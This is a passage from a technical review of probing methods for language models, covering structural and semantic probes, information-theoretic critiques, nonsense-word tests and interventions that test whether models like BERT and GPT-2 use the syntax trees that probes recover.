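*Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies* (2020) uses a linear probe that predicts each link separately, because a word in a semantic graph can have several heads. It compares this probe, which works on frozen RoBERTa vectors, with a full parser that adds non-linear layers and finetunes the language model. The gap between their scores indicates how much of the parser's performance depends on the extra layers and finetuning. Like the phrase classifiers, the probe scores pairs of words with trained weights rather than by the distance between their vectors.

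*Bird's Eye* (2021) moves further from geometry by estimating the mutual information between the word vectors and a semantic graph, which measures how much the vectors reveal about the graph in any form. The graphs follow Abstract Meaning Representation, which drops articles and tenses and allows loops, so an automatic aligner first has to match words to nodes. The method also ignores the direction and type of each link in its syntactic graphs. A high value would show that the vectors contain information about the graph, but not whether a linear map could turn that information into distances.

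Of these semantic tests, only the Polar Probe of Diego-Simón and colleagues, extended in 2026 to relations such as kinship, uses both distance and direction. It works even when the text describes a structure that is new to the model. It recovers relations that a text states between people or things, not the links between predicates and arguments that linguists annotate within a sentence, so success with kinship does not imply success with semantic graphs in general. Because it relies on flat space, the probe also cannot represent some graphs with shared arguments.

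### Coreference and discourse

Coreference links expressions that refer to the same thing, such as *Nader* and *he* in "I voted for Nader because he was most aligned with my values", an example from the survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021). The survey describes work in which researchers measured how often BERT's attention weights connect a mention's head word to the head word of an earlier mention of the same thing. Using attention this way was more than 10 points more accurate than matching identical words and about as accurate as a rule-based system. These results concern attention and don't establish how the word vectors are arranged.

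Coreference would suit a geometric test well. If two expressions each refer to the same person as a third, they also refer to the same person as each other. The relation thus sorts expressions into separate groups, so the many-to-many problem that affects *wheel* and *car* cannot arise. A linear map could send all mentions of one person to a single point, with the points for different people one unit apart. No published work seems to have tested this.

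Rhetorical Structure Theory describes structure beyond the sentence. It represents a text as a tree whose leaves are short stretches of text, roughly clauses, and whose links state how one part relates to another and usually which is more central. *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models* (2020) converts such trees into numerical features and compares them with the models' representations. *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (2021) covers seven models, four languages and seven tasks. It finds that the encoder of BART, a model that reads a text and then generates one, does best overall, and that BERT does surprisingly well.

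Neither paper tests whether distances between vectors match distances in the discourse tree. Such a test is geometrically possible, because a discourse tree can be embedded exactly, like any other tree. In practice, though, a structural probe would need one vector for each clause, and the result might depend on how the researcher combines the word vectors.

### Results by property

| Property | Geometric form tested | Result | Main doubt |
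|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | One direction per category | Above 90% in most languages | Much of it is visible in the word form |
| Lemma | One direction per lemma | High at the bottom, falling with depth | Random labels are almost as easy to learn |
| Inflectional and derivational word pairs | La + Rb = 0 | Zero error | Random vectors could also reach zero |
| Encyclopedic and lexicographic word pairs | La + Rb = 0 | Errors of 0.45 to 0.92 | The equation excludes most many-to-many relations |
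| WordNet hierarchy | Distance and depth | Correlations of 0.80 and 0.88 | The probe may learn each word's place |
| Position in the sentence | Distance and depth | Correlations of 0.98 | BERT receives positions at the input |
| Grammaticality | One direction per model | Transfers across constructions, less reliably across languages | Modest accuracy, and no link to sentence structure |
| Phrases | Linear classifiers on words and pairs | Predictions combine into full trees | Distances not tested |
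| Semantic dependencies | Linear scores for pairs of words | Yields graphs with several heads per word | Distances not tested |
| Relations stated in a text | Distance and direction | Recovers new structures from a description | Limited to graphs that fit flat space |
| Coreference | None; attention weights only | About as good as a rule-based system | No test of the word vectors' geometry |
| Discourse trees | None; features and other probing tasks | BART's encoder best overall | No test of distances between clauses |
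| Binding, ellipsis, scope | None; acceptability only | 63 to 77% on related BLiMP categories | Does not test the relations themselves |

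## Judging what a success or a failure shows

Researchers often cite a high probing score as evidence that a language model encodes syntax. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Hall Maudslay and Cotterell quote a paper that cites Hewitt and Manning for "impressive degrees of syntactic structure" in such models, and they note that Hewitt and Manning were more reserved. Such claims are a problem partly because "encodes syntax" can mean something that is true of almost any network, even before training, or something that no probe can establish without a further experiment.

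### Why researchers restrict the probe

A powerful probe may learn linguistic structure itself instead of finding it in the model's vectors, as Chen and colleagues' hyperbolic probe did once they added a small recurrent network to it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, warned that an expressive enough probe with enough training data could learn any task from those vectors. Many researchers therefore prefer simple probes, reasoning that they can only find structure the vectors already contain.

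### The information argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected this preference. They defined probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing a word's vector reduces our uncertainty about a linguistic property such as its part of speech:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T before we see the vector R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of all words were nouns and half were verbs, H(T) would be 1 bit. If the vector always showed which of the two a word was, H(T | R) would be 0 bits, so the mutual information would be 1 bit.

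Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the right answer) is an upper bound on it. The probe with the lowest loss therefore gives the closest estimate. This definition gives no reason to limit the probe's complexity, and it does not distinguish a probe that learns the task from a vector that encodes the answer.

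The same definition leads to an awkward conclusion:

1. A language model computes its vectors from the sentence, and processing cannot add information. The vectors therefore contain at most as much information about the syntax as the sentence does.
2. Different sentences almost certainly produce different vectors. There are infinitely many more possible vectors than sentences, so an exact coincidence is vanishingly unlikely (if we ignore rounding).
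3. The vectors therefore identify the sentence, and some function converts them back into it.
4. That function is also a form of processing, so the recovered sentence contains at most as much information about the syntax as the vectors do.
5. The sentence and its vectors must therefore contain exactly the same amount.

We therefore know before training any probe that BERT's vectors contain all the syntactic information in the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues themselves concluded that, on their definition, searching for syntax in the vectors makes no sense.

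The argument also applies to an untrained network, and even to a list of fixed vectors, one for each word in order, because that list identifies the sentence just as well. Yet in the 2019 experiments the structural probe recovered far more links from ELMo than from an untrained network, and far more from the untrained network than from context-free vectors. These differences must come from how each representation arranges information about the sentence, rather than how much it contains.

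Even when Pimentel and colleagues searched for the best probe, their results reflected what the probes could learn from the available data rather than how much information the representations contained. They estimated the information about parts of speech in 11 languages, training 50 neural networks for each estimate and keeping the best. In six of the languages, the estimate was lower for multilingual BERT than for fastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector. In Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and fastText left only 0.23. Their theory rules out BERT having less information, because a BERT vector identifies the word and so must contain at least as much information as any fixed vector for it. They attribute the lower estimates to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data.

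They also tested how well probes could predict the relation between a word and its head from the vectors of both. BERT did better than fastText in every language, with the largest gain, 12 per cent, in English. That gain looks small because it is a share of the total uncertainty, 4.48 bits. FastText left 1.00 bit unresolved and BERT left 0.45, so context removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained given the two words alone.

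### Information that a probe can use

The natural reply is that a model's vectors make syntax easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and urge researchers to define "easier" rigorously. They mention *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu and colleagues, 2020) as one possible attempt. In this approach, researchers first choose a probe family, then measure uncertainty by the best predictions that any member of the family can make. Usable information is how much the vector reduces that uncertainty.

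Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, one for the subject's number and one for the verb's, each 0 for singular and 1 for plural. All four combinations are equally common, and the probe must predict whether the subject and verb agree. The two coordinates determine the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe that outputs probabilities can do no better than assign 50 per cent to each answer in every case, so the information usable by linear probes is zero.

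A third coordinate, the product of the first two, adds no new information, but it makes agreement readable by a linear probe. The sum of the first two coordinates minus twice the third is 0 when the subject and verb agree and 1 when they do not, so the probe can give the right answer every time. The information it can use rises from 0 to 1 bit. The layers of a language model may do something similar when they combine words, which would explain how a trained network can score higher than an untrained one without containing more information.

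Another measure, by Voita and Titov (2020), reflects how much effort it takes to extract a property. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes it as the length of the description needed to convey both the size of the probe and the amount of data it needs to do well. If probes for two models are equally accurate but one needs ten times as many training sentences, description length would show the difference, while accuracy would not.

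With either measure, a result depends on both the model and the probe family, so a different family may rank the same models differently. This is not a serious limitation for a structural probe, because its family, a linear map followed by a squared distance, is the hypothesis under test.

### When the map is unrestricted

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers must still choose a family when they intervene on the model instead of only reading its vectors. The paper studies causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

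One of their tasks uses texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with *Juana*. A simple algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and outputs the other name. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, the researcher trains an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the vector at one layer in new coordinates. A few of these coordinates are supposed to hold the stored fact. The researcher replaces their values with those from another text, converts the result back into an ordinary vector and runs the rest of the network. The trial succeeds if the network outputs the name that the algorithm would output after the same swap.

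If the alignment map can be any invertible function, Sutter and colleagues prove, a perfect one exists for every network that solves the task and every algorithm that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer's vector identifies the input and that some vector at each layer leads to every possible output. (The others are that the inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.)

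The information argument relies on the first assumption, that the vector identifies the text, and this assumption has a similar effect here. It means the map can compute who the giver is and write the answer into the chosen coordinates. After the swap, the map's inverse can output whichever vector makes the rest of the network produce the right name. The map then performs all the computation that the test was meant to find in the network.

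Such maps can also be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained them on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest had learned the task. A non-linear map with eight layers aligned the 410-million-parameter model with the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, including the start, when its weights were random. Non-linear maps also aligned untrained models of every size perfectly. The theorem does not cover untrained models, because it applies only to networks that solve the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their success during training followed the model's accuracy.

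The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map may miss information encoded in another form, an unrestricted map succeeds everywhere, and nobody has a principled way to choose a point in between. The results over training may seem to favour linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues share that intuition, but they say they cannot justify it formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise reporting how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map.

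One of their experiments suggests a more practical safeguard, which is to test a map on texts that share no names with the training texts. The maps did well on new texts with familiar names, so an ordinary test set did not expose their flaw, but they failed when the names were new. A map that had recovered the model's own record of who gave what to whom should not depend on the names.

### When a restricted probe fails

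Restricting a probe to linear maps limits what its failure can show. White and colleagues call this restriction seemingly arbitrary, since there is no reason in advance to expect BERT to store syntax in a linearly accessible form. A structural probe's failure rules out one arrangement of the tree, but the representations may still encode it in another way.

A small invented code shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a model gave every word two numbers, its own position in the sentence and the position of its head, with 0 for the root:

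| Word | The | cat | quickly | chased | the | mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Head's position | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The code contains the whole tree, including the direction of every link. A probe with one linear map for dependents and another for heads could easily read it by subtracting the candidate head's position from the number that the dependent stores for its head. The result is zero exactly when the two words are linked.

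No structural probe can recover this tree. *Cat*, *quickly* and *mouse* have the same head, so their vectors differ only in position, and any linear map puts them on a straight line. Measured in steps of one position, *cat* and *quickly* are 1 apart and *quickly* and *mouse* are 3 apart. For the minimum spanning tree to contain only the true links, *chased* has to be closer to *cat* than *quickly* is, and closer to *mouse* than *quickly* is. It would have to lie less than 1 from *cat* and less than 3 from *mouse*. But *cat* and *mouse* are 4 apart, so no such point exists. (A map that ignores position puts all three words at the same point, which is no better.)

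Nobody has shown that language models use this code, but the same explanation could account for a low score on a real model. A more ordinary explanation could be that training did not find the best map. The low score carries more weight if the same probe, trained on the same amount of data, recovers a structure of similar complexity from the same vectors. It carries still more weight if other kinds of probes also fail.

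### Four different claims

"The model encodes the tree" can therefore mean at least four things:

| Claim | What would establish it | In the position code |
|---|---|---|
| Some function can recover the tree | Different sentences have different vectors | True |
| A stated probe family can recover the tree | A member of the family does well on new sentences, and much better than on baseline vectors | True for a pair of linear maps, false for structural probes |
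| The vectors form a particular geometry | After one linear map, squared distances match tree distances | False |
| The model uses the tree | Changing the tree in the vectors changes the model's output as the new tree predicts | Unknown |

If the vectors have the right geometry, a structural probe can recover the tree, and so can any probe family that includes structural probes. The reverse does not hold, and the position code is an example. A probe's success or failure also doesn't establish whether the model uses the tree. A model that uses a tree must have some way of recovering it from the vectors, but that way may be outside the probe family, so the probe may miss the tree. The model may also not use a tree that the probe recovers perfectly, so testing whether it does requires changing the vectors.

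Much of the disagreement about probing arises because people move between these claims without saying so. A paper may report that a linear map recovers most links, which is a result about a probe family. Others may then cite it as showing that the model "represents syntax", which suggests that the model uses syntax. Buder-Gröndahl makes the philosophical version of this criticism in *Linguistic representations in large language models*. He argues that language models trivially have linguistic representations on some readings of the term and trivially lack them on others, and that an informative reading, which has to fall between these, is harder to find than one would expect.

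The information argument makes it trivially true that a model represents a property, because it counts anything that some function can recover from the model's vectors. Requiring the model to contain discrete symbols for words and links, like the diagram in a linguistics textbook, would presumably make the claim trivially false. The geometric claim avoids both problems, since it can fail, and for untrained networks it largely does. It is less clear whether a geometric success shows that the model represents the property. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) sets out three criteria for saying that part of a model represents a property, and its tests combine probes with interventions that remove or correct the relevant information. By a standard like that, a geometric success alone is incomplete evidence.

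### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe has memorised its answers. Li and Subramani used a control task when they gave random labels to word forms. Selectivity is how much better a probe does on the real labels than on the random ones.

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines but object to using control tasks for this. Real words can be ambiguous, as *love* can be a noun or a verb, whereas a control task gives each word a single fixed label. The ideal probe for a control task is therefore a lookup table that returns the stored label for a known word and the most common label for a new one. With ten equally common labels and 5 per cent new words in the test set, it would be right 95.5 per cent of the time. Choosing probes for high selectivity thus means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason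 to penalise memorising, since learning a language involves memorising many words. Their objection matters less if the question is what context adds to a word's vector, because a probe that memorises words makes that harder to measure.

White and colleagues did not use selectivity for their structural probes because control tasks assign answers to word forms, while a tree belongs to a sentence. In "The cat quickly chased the mouse", the first *the* is three links from *mouse* and the second is one link from it, so no rule based on word forms alone could give both distances. Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity for probes that predict links between words, though they still preferred a less selective neural network there because it was more accurate. But when a random rule assigns each word form a head, the resulting links may not form a tree, so the rule doesn't supply the distances that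 a structural probe needs. Depth is easier to adapt, because a researcher could give each word form a random depth and test how well a depth probe learns it.

For distances, two other baselines test most of the same things. A probe given context-free vectors has only the identity of the words to use, and in 2019 such probes did not do very well. Random trees test whether a probe can memorise arbitrary structures. Limisiewicz and Mareček's probes barely fitted random trees even on the training sentences, so a linear structural probe evidently memorises trees poorly. It may still learn general patterns from its training trees, such as linking an article to a nearby noun, which requires only vectors that encode each word's class and neighbours.

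### Untrained models

An untrained network is a good test of how far such habits can go. Its random weights mix the vectors of nearby words, so each vector reflects the word and its surroundings but nothing learned from text. For both ELMo and multilingual BERT, probes recovered more than two thirds as many links from the random version as from the trained one.

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one is a particularly good way to test the geometric claim. Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer's vectors almost certainly identify its input. The trained and untrained versions therefore contain the same information about the sentence, and the gap between their probe scores reflects how training arranged that information. The comparison also shows when a probe is too powerful. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps did as well on random networks as on trained ones,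 whereas the structural probe does much worse on random ones.

However, the gap does not measure how much syntax the model has learned, because training also teaches it what words mean and which tend to occur together, and either could help a probe find links. In "the child ate the soup with a spoon", knowing what spoons are for is enough to connect *spoon* with *ate* rather than *soup*. Separating syntax from meaning requires sentences whose links cannot be inferred from what the words mean.

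### Sentences made of nonsense words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell based such sentences on Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", whose invented words follow the rules of English grammar. They started from a database of one-syllable strings that look like English words, kept those that earlier research had found most plausible, and added regular endings to make 1,361 invented words. They then took the test sentences of the English Web Treebank and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs at random with invented words in the same grammatical form. They kept articles, prepositions and other function words, along with each sentence's syntax tree. For example, "The dog chases a small cat" might become "The smeb trilks a vung plome".

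Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained two kinds of linear probe on ordinary sentences, one with Hewitt and Manning's distance loss and one with a loss like those used to train parsers. They then tested the probes on ordinary sentences and on grammatical sentences made of nonsense words, using representations from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They argued that a probe that had isolated syntax should do equally well on both sets.

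Every combination of model and probe did worse on the nonsense sentences. With the parser-style loss, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. All three still outperformed the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that combined fastText vectors with word positions.

They scored the distance-trained probe by its distance correlation and compared it with a "majority tree", which links the positions that are most often linked in training sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. The majority tree ignores the words, so its score is the same on both sets. The models' correlations therefore fell by 0.041 for BERT and 0.057 for RoBERTa. GPT-2 ended up at 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

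BERT lost 53 per cent of its lead and RoBERTa 77 per cent. These percentages are large partly because the leads were small to begin with. A tree that ignores the words already gets the order of many distances right. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that few undirected, unlabelled trees are possible, only 125 for a sentence of five words. Adding directions and 36 types of relation would raise the number to more than a billion.

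### What the drop shows

The probes rely on some property of real content words that the invented words in the nonsense sentences lack. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell call this property semantic information, but replacing a real word with an invented one removes more than its meaning.

Replacing real words with invented ones removes most of the evidence for their word class. A model can learn in training that *dog* is usually a noun, but it has to infer the class of *smeb* from the surrounding words, and *trilks* could be a plural noun or a verb. Real verbs also have known grammatical requirements. For example, *put* needs an object and a place, and *sleep* takes no object. An invented verb doesn't provide this information. The missing information is about particular words, but much of it is syntactic.

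The treebank's tree may also no longer be the only correct one. In "the smeb trilks the plome with a vung", the phrase "with a vung" could attach to *trilks* or to *plome*. The test counts only the original sentence's analysis as correct, so even a perfect representation of syntax would lose some points.

The way models split words may have worsened GPT-2's result. When a model split a word into pieces, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell represented the word by the vector of its first piece. In BERT and RoBERTa that vector can reflect the later pieces, but in GPT-2 it depends only on the first piece and the text before it. If GPT-2 split *trilks* after the first few letters, the vector given to the probe could not reflect the remaining letters, including the *-s*. Invented words probably need splitting much more often than common ones, so splitting could explain part of GPT-2's poor result without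 any appeal to meaning.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the weakness could lie in the probes. The probes were trained only on ordinary sentences, and this training did not penalise using clues from word meaning. The two researchers wanted to train probes on nonsense sentences too but did not have enough invented words. BERT's remaining 20-point lead in UUAS on the nonsense sentences must come mostly from function words, endings and word order, because those sentences contain little else a model could recognise. So the geometry does not depend entirely on familiar content words, though scores on ordinary text overstate how much of it is independent of them.

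### Nonsense words and surprising words

These results seem to conflict with the 2025 finding by Diego-Simón and colleagues that the predictability of words hardly affects a probe's accuracy. Invented words are also unexpected, yet they lower accuracy a great deal.

Diego-Simón and colleagues compared links between real words to which a model assigned higher or lower probability in context. If "the boy near the girl" continues with *yodels* instead of *sings*, the verb is less likely, but the model has seen it in training and can still represent it as an intransitive verb with a human subject. The nonsense test, by contrast, replaces most of the content words in a sentence with words the model has never learned, so the model cannot use one familiar word to interpret the next. Accuracy can therefore be insensitive to how expected a word is and still depend heavily on whether the model has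 learned the word.

Sentences like Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which combine real words in ways that make no sense, would help to separate these explanations. A researcher could create them by replacing each content word in a treebank with a random real word of the same class. Replacement verbs would also need to have the same grammatical requirements as the originals. If a probe did nearly as well on these sentences as on ordinary ones, its drop on nonsense words would come mainly from unfamiliar vocabulary. If it did as badly as on nonsense words, it would be relying on plausible combinations of meanings, and its score on ordinary text would be much weaker evidence of syntax.

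## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

There are two ways to test the last of the four claims about encoding, that the model uses the tree. One is to compare many models and check whether those with higher probe scores also make better grammatical choices. The other is to change the probed part of the word vectors inside one model and check whether its output changes to match the new tree. Comparing models is easier, but any correlation could have a common cause, such as better vectors in general.

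### Probe scores and grammatical choices in 32 models

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one process text from left to right, such as GPT-2 and Llama 3, and the rest include RoBERTa and T5. The researchers trained three syntactic probes on automatically parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank: a structural probe of rank 256, Limisiewicz and Mareček's version with a rotation and a stretch, and a probe that chooses each word's head using distances after a linear map.

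The researchers measured behaviour with BLiMP, which has 1,000 sentence pairs in each of its 67 sets. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For each model, they applied the best probe of each kind to the grammatical sentences, then fitted a straight line that predicts BLiMP accuracy from the probe's score.

A fourth probe served as a control. It predicted the distance between two words' GloVe vectors, and only for words with the same part of speech, so it needed good word vectors but no syntax.

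| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and stretch | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Choice of head | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| GloVe distances | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with 10 more points of UUAS has 1.3 more points of BLiMP accuracy on average. None of the four slopes is statistically significant, and the non-syntactic probe predicts accuracy about as well as the best syntactic one.

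Agarwal and colleagues also tested 13 grammatical phenomena separately. Only the agreement of words like *herself* with their antecedents was significantly related to a syntactic probe, and not to the head-choosing one. They advise caution even there, because the GloVe probe predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms equally well, with an adjusted R² of 0.30. For subject-verb agreement, where one would most expect the tree to matter, the slope was slightly negative.

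### Why the scores might not predict behaviour

The 32 models may be too few, and too similar in BLiMP accuracy, to reveal a modest relation. The structural probe's published slope and p-value imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.30 for the slope, so ten more points of UUAS could still go with three more points of BLiMP accuracy. With 32 independent models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant, and about 0.5 to survive the correction for testing 13 phenomena. These models are not fully independent, since GPT-2, Pythia and T5 each appear in four sizes.

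Another reason is that UUAS averages over all the links in a sentence, while a BLiMP pair may depend on only one of them. Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult sets and checked a single critical link in each sentence, such as the link between *prints* and *aggravate* in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina". In three of the four sets, the probe's result on the link matched the model's result on the pair in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases for most models.

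This match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe and the model each succeed. Suppose the probe finds the link in half of the sentences and the model gets 90 per cent of the pairs right. Their results will match 50 per cent of the time if they are unrelated, and 60 per cent of the time if they are as closely related as these figures allow.

Timing also complicates the test for subject–verb agreement. A left-to-right model chooses between *aggravate* and *aggravates* using the vectors of the words before the verb, but the critical link involves the verb's own vector, which the model computes only after the verb is in place. The model could therefore choose the correct form and then fail to place the verb's vector near its subject's, or the reverse. It would be better to test whether the earlier vectors single out *prints* as the noun that still needs a verb.

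Agarwal and colleagues also compared sentences within each model. Only 8 of the 67 sets had five or more models whose UUAS was significantly higher on the pairs they got right than on the pairs they got wrong. Together, the results are good evidence that a probe score cannot replace a test of grammatical behaviour, but much weaker evidence that models ignore the trees, because the researchers changed nothing inside the models.

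### Encoded but not decoded

The remaining explanation is that a model encodes the structure and then fails to use it. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu and colleagues tested this with their sentences about who is to leave (John in "John promised Mary to leave", Mary in "John told Mary to leave"). They used 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, and measured three levels of access to the answer:

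1. For behaviour, they asked the model who is to leave, in two question formats, and compared the probabilities of the two names.
2. For readout, they applied the model's own output map, which normally turns its last layer into word predictions, to the vectors of earlier layers.
3. For recoverability, they trained linear classifiers on the vectors of the names and the lower verb.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the best layer for readout and the best combination of layer and words for the classifier:

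| Model | Behaviour | Readout | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 59.4 | 70.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2 | 79.2 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 57.3 | 68.8 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 51.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 46.9 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

The gap between the model's accuracy and the classifier's was widest for verbs like *promised*. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered 25 per cent of these questions correctly, while a classifier on its vectors was right 90 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model encodes the right person but defaults to the nearest noun when it answers.

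The method partly determines the order of the three levels, because the classifier score is the best of many attempts while the behaviour score is an average of two. With 48 sentences, the best of 20 independent random guessers would score about 63 per cent, so the lowest classifier scores in the table may not reflect any encoding.

A more serious problem is that the classifiers had mostly learned which verbs go with which answer. When Lu and colleagues tested them on main verbs that were missing from the training data, accuracy on the *promised* type fell to between 8 and 50 per cent in six of the seven models. Accuracy on the *told* type held up, but memorisation may explain this too. According to Lu and colleagues, the 24 sentences of the *promised* type use only nine different verbs, which leaves 23 for the *told* type. A classifier that memorised the nine and chose the nearer noun for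 every other verb would produce the same pattern.

The classifier passed the test with new verbs only on Qwen3-14B Instruct, where it scored 97 per cent. The model itself scored as low as 58 per cent on the *promised* type in one format, but 94 or 96 per cent, depending on the wording, when Lu and colleagues presented the two options in both orders and averaged the results. A third scoring method, without this averaging, gave 50 per cent. So the one model in which the classifier clearly finds the relation can also use it when asked in a suitable way. The gap between the classifier and the model's behaviour is larger in the smaller models, but there the classifier may be finding only the identity of the verb.

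### Changing a parse inside the model

An intervention avoids comparisons between models altogether. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used sentences with two possible parses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [blank] falling". If the woman saw both the boy and the dog, the blank should be *were*. If *the dog* starts a new clause, it should be *was*. Their method has five steps:

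1. Run the model up to a chosen layer and take the word vectors.
2. Write down the tree distances or depths for one of the two parses.
3. Keep the trained probe fixed and adjust the word vectors in small steps, each of which brings the probe's predictions closer to that parse.
4. Put the changed vectors back and run the remaining layers.
5. Repeat with the other parse and compare the model's predictions for the blank.

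If the model uses what the probe finds, the first parse should make *were* more likely and the second should make *was* more likely. The words are the same in both cases, so only the changes to the vectors can cause a difference.

Tucker and colleagues applied this to every layer of a BERT-large model trained to fill in blanks. Distance probes had the expected effect. With their most effective probe, the plural parse raised the probability of plural verbs more than the singular parse did at layers 4 to 21. They found a similar effect for "When the dog scratched the vet [blank] ran", where one parse calls for a noun such as *she* and the other for an adverb such as *immediately*. Depth probes predicted depth well but had no consistent effect.

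They also tested a BERT model trained further to answer questions. For example, after "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", they asked it who had the telescope. No probe had a consistent effect on this model's answers, which changed more with the choice of layer than with the choice of parse.

The most effective probe was a three-layer neural network, and the linear distance probe had a smaller effect. With a linear probe, plain gradient descent can only move the vectors within the dimensions that the probe's map keeps, so a change in output would be evidence that BERT uses those dimensions. (The experiment used Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately and can move the vectors outside those dimensions.) Gradients from a non-linear probe can move the vectors in any direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that BERT uses information about tree distance than that it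 uses the squared distances of a structural probe.

### Redundant copies

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) explored another possible explanation for the null results in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* The vectors may contain two copies of the syntax tree, with the later layers using one while the probe has learned to use the other. Changing the vectors through the probe would then alter only the probe's copy, so the output would stay the same even though the model uses syntax.

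They looked for redundancy in BERT-base by estimating how much information about depth each half of a word vector contains. In the model that fills in blanks, the first 384 numbers contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits), the last 384 contained 2.6, and all 768 contained only 2.7, so most of the information in each half is also in the other. The halves need not be separate copies, because a single direction spread across all 768 numbers would also be partly visible in each half, and changing one half would still move the vector along that direction.

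Their remedy was the dropout probe, which receives only a random part of each vector at each training step. It cannot rely on one copy of the information, so it learns to use them all. With a dropout rate of 40 per cent, depth probes began to shift the fill-in-the-blank model's predictions. Both distance and depth probes began to change the question-answering model's answers, mostly on sentences with *and*. Longer training also helped, as even the ordinary distance probe had a small effect after 100 passes through the data instead of 30.

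Dropout lowered the probes' accuracy, so the probe with the best score was not the best at finding what the model uses. This is another reason why scores and behaviour may not match. A dropout probe may also be less specific, because a probe that has to use every available clue can change word class or other information that merely correlates with depth.

Tucker and colleagues then used the method to correct the question-answering model. For questions like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?", they moved the layer 4 vectors towards the right parse, and the answers improved. The outputs of two other models, trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, never shifted by more than 1 per cent. Those models predicted that the second sentence followed in every ambiguous example, whatever the parse, so they may have used a shortcut that needs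 no syntax.

### Partial trees in left-to-right models

Unlike BERT, a left-to-right model has to predict each word without access to the rest of the sentence's tree. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 handles this. In "Even though the band left the party went on", *the party* first looks like the object of *left* and then turns out to be the subject of *went*. GPT-2 cannot revise the vectors of *left* and *party* after reading *went*, but the structural probe still recovered the right tree. The vector for *party* is closer to the vector for *went* than to the vector for *left*, so once *went* is added, the minimum spanning tree links *party* to *went* instead of *left*.

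A spanning tree connects every word, so it cannot show that a word has no head yet. Eisape and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the steps of a parser that keeps a stack, an ordered list of unfinished pieces of the tree. At each step the parser either links the top two pieces, in either direction, or moves on to the next word. One probe predicted these steps from a structural probe's distances and depths, and another passed the vectors of the top two pieces through a small neural network.

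The neural network parsed better. They concluded that the best account of parsing in GPT-2 "may be stack-based but not necessarily geometry-based", although one would expect a more flexible probe to score higher anyway. They also reported that the probes predict which continuation of an ambiguous sentence GPT-2 assigns a higher probability, and that using the probes to change GPT-2's vectors steers its behaviour. These probes are closer to the agreement problem than probes on finished sentences, because the partial tree is available before the model chooses the next word.

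### Removing a hierarchy from a task

A researcher can also remove a structure instead of changing it, as Dawes and colleagues did in *H-Probes*. The trees they removed were hierarchies that belong to a task, not parses of sentences, so the results cannot show whether a model uses syntax, but they illustrate what removal can establish.

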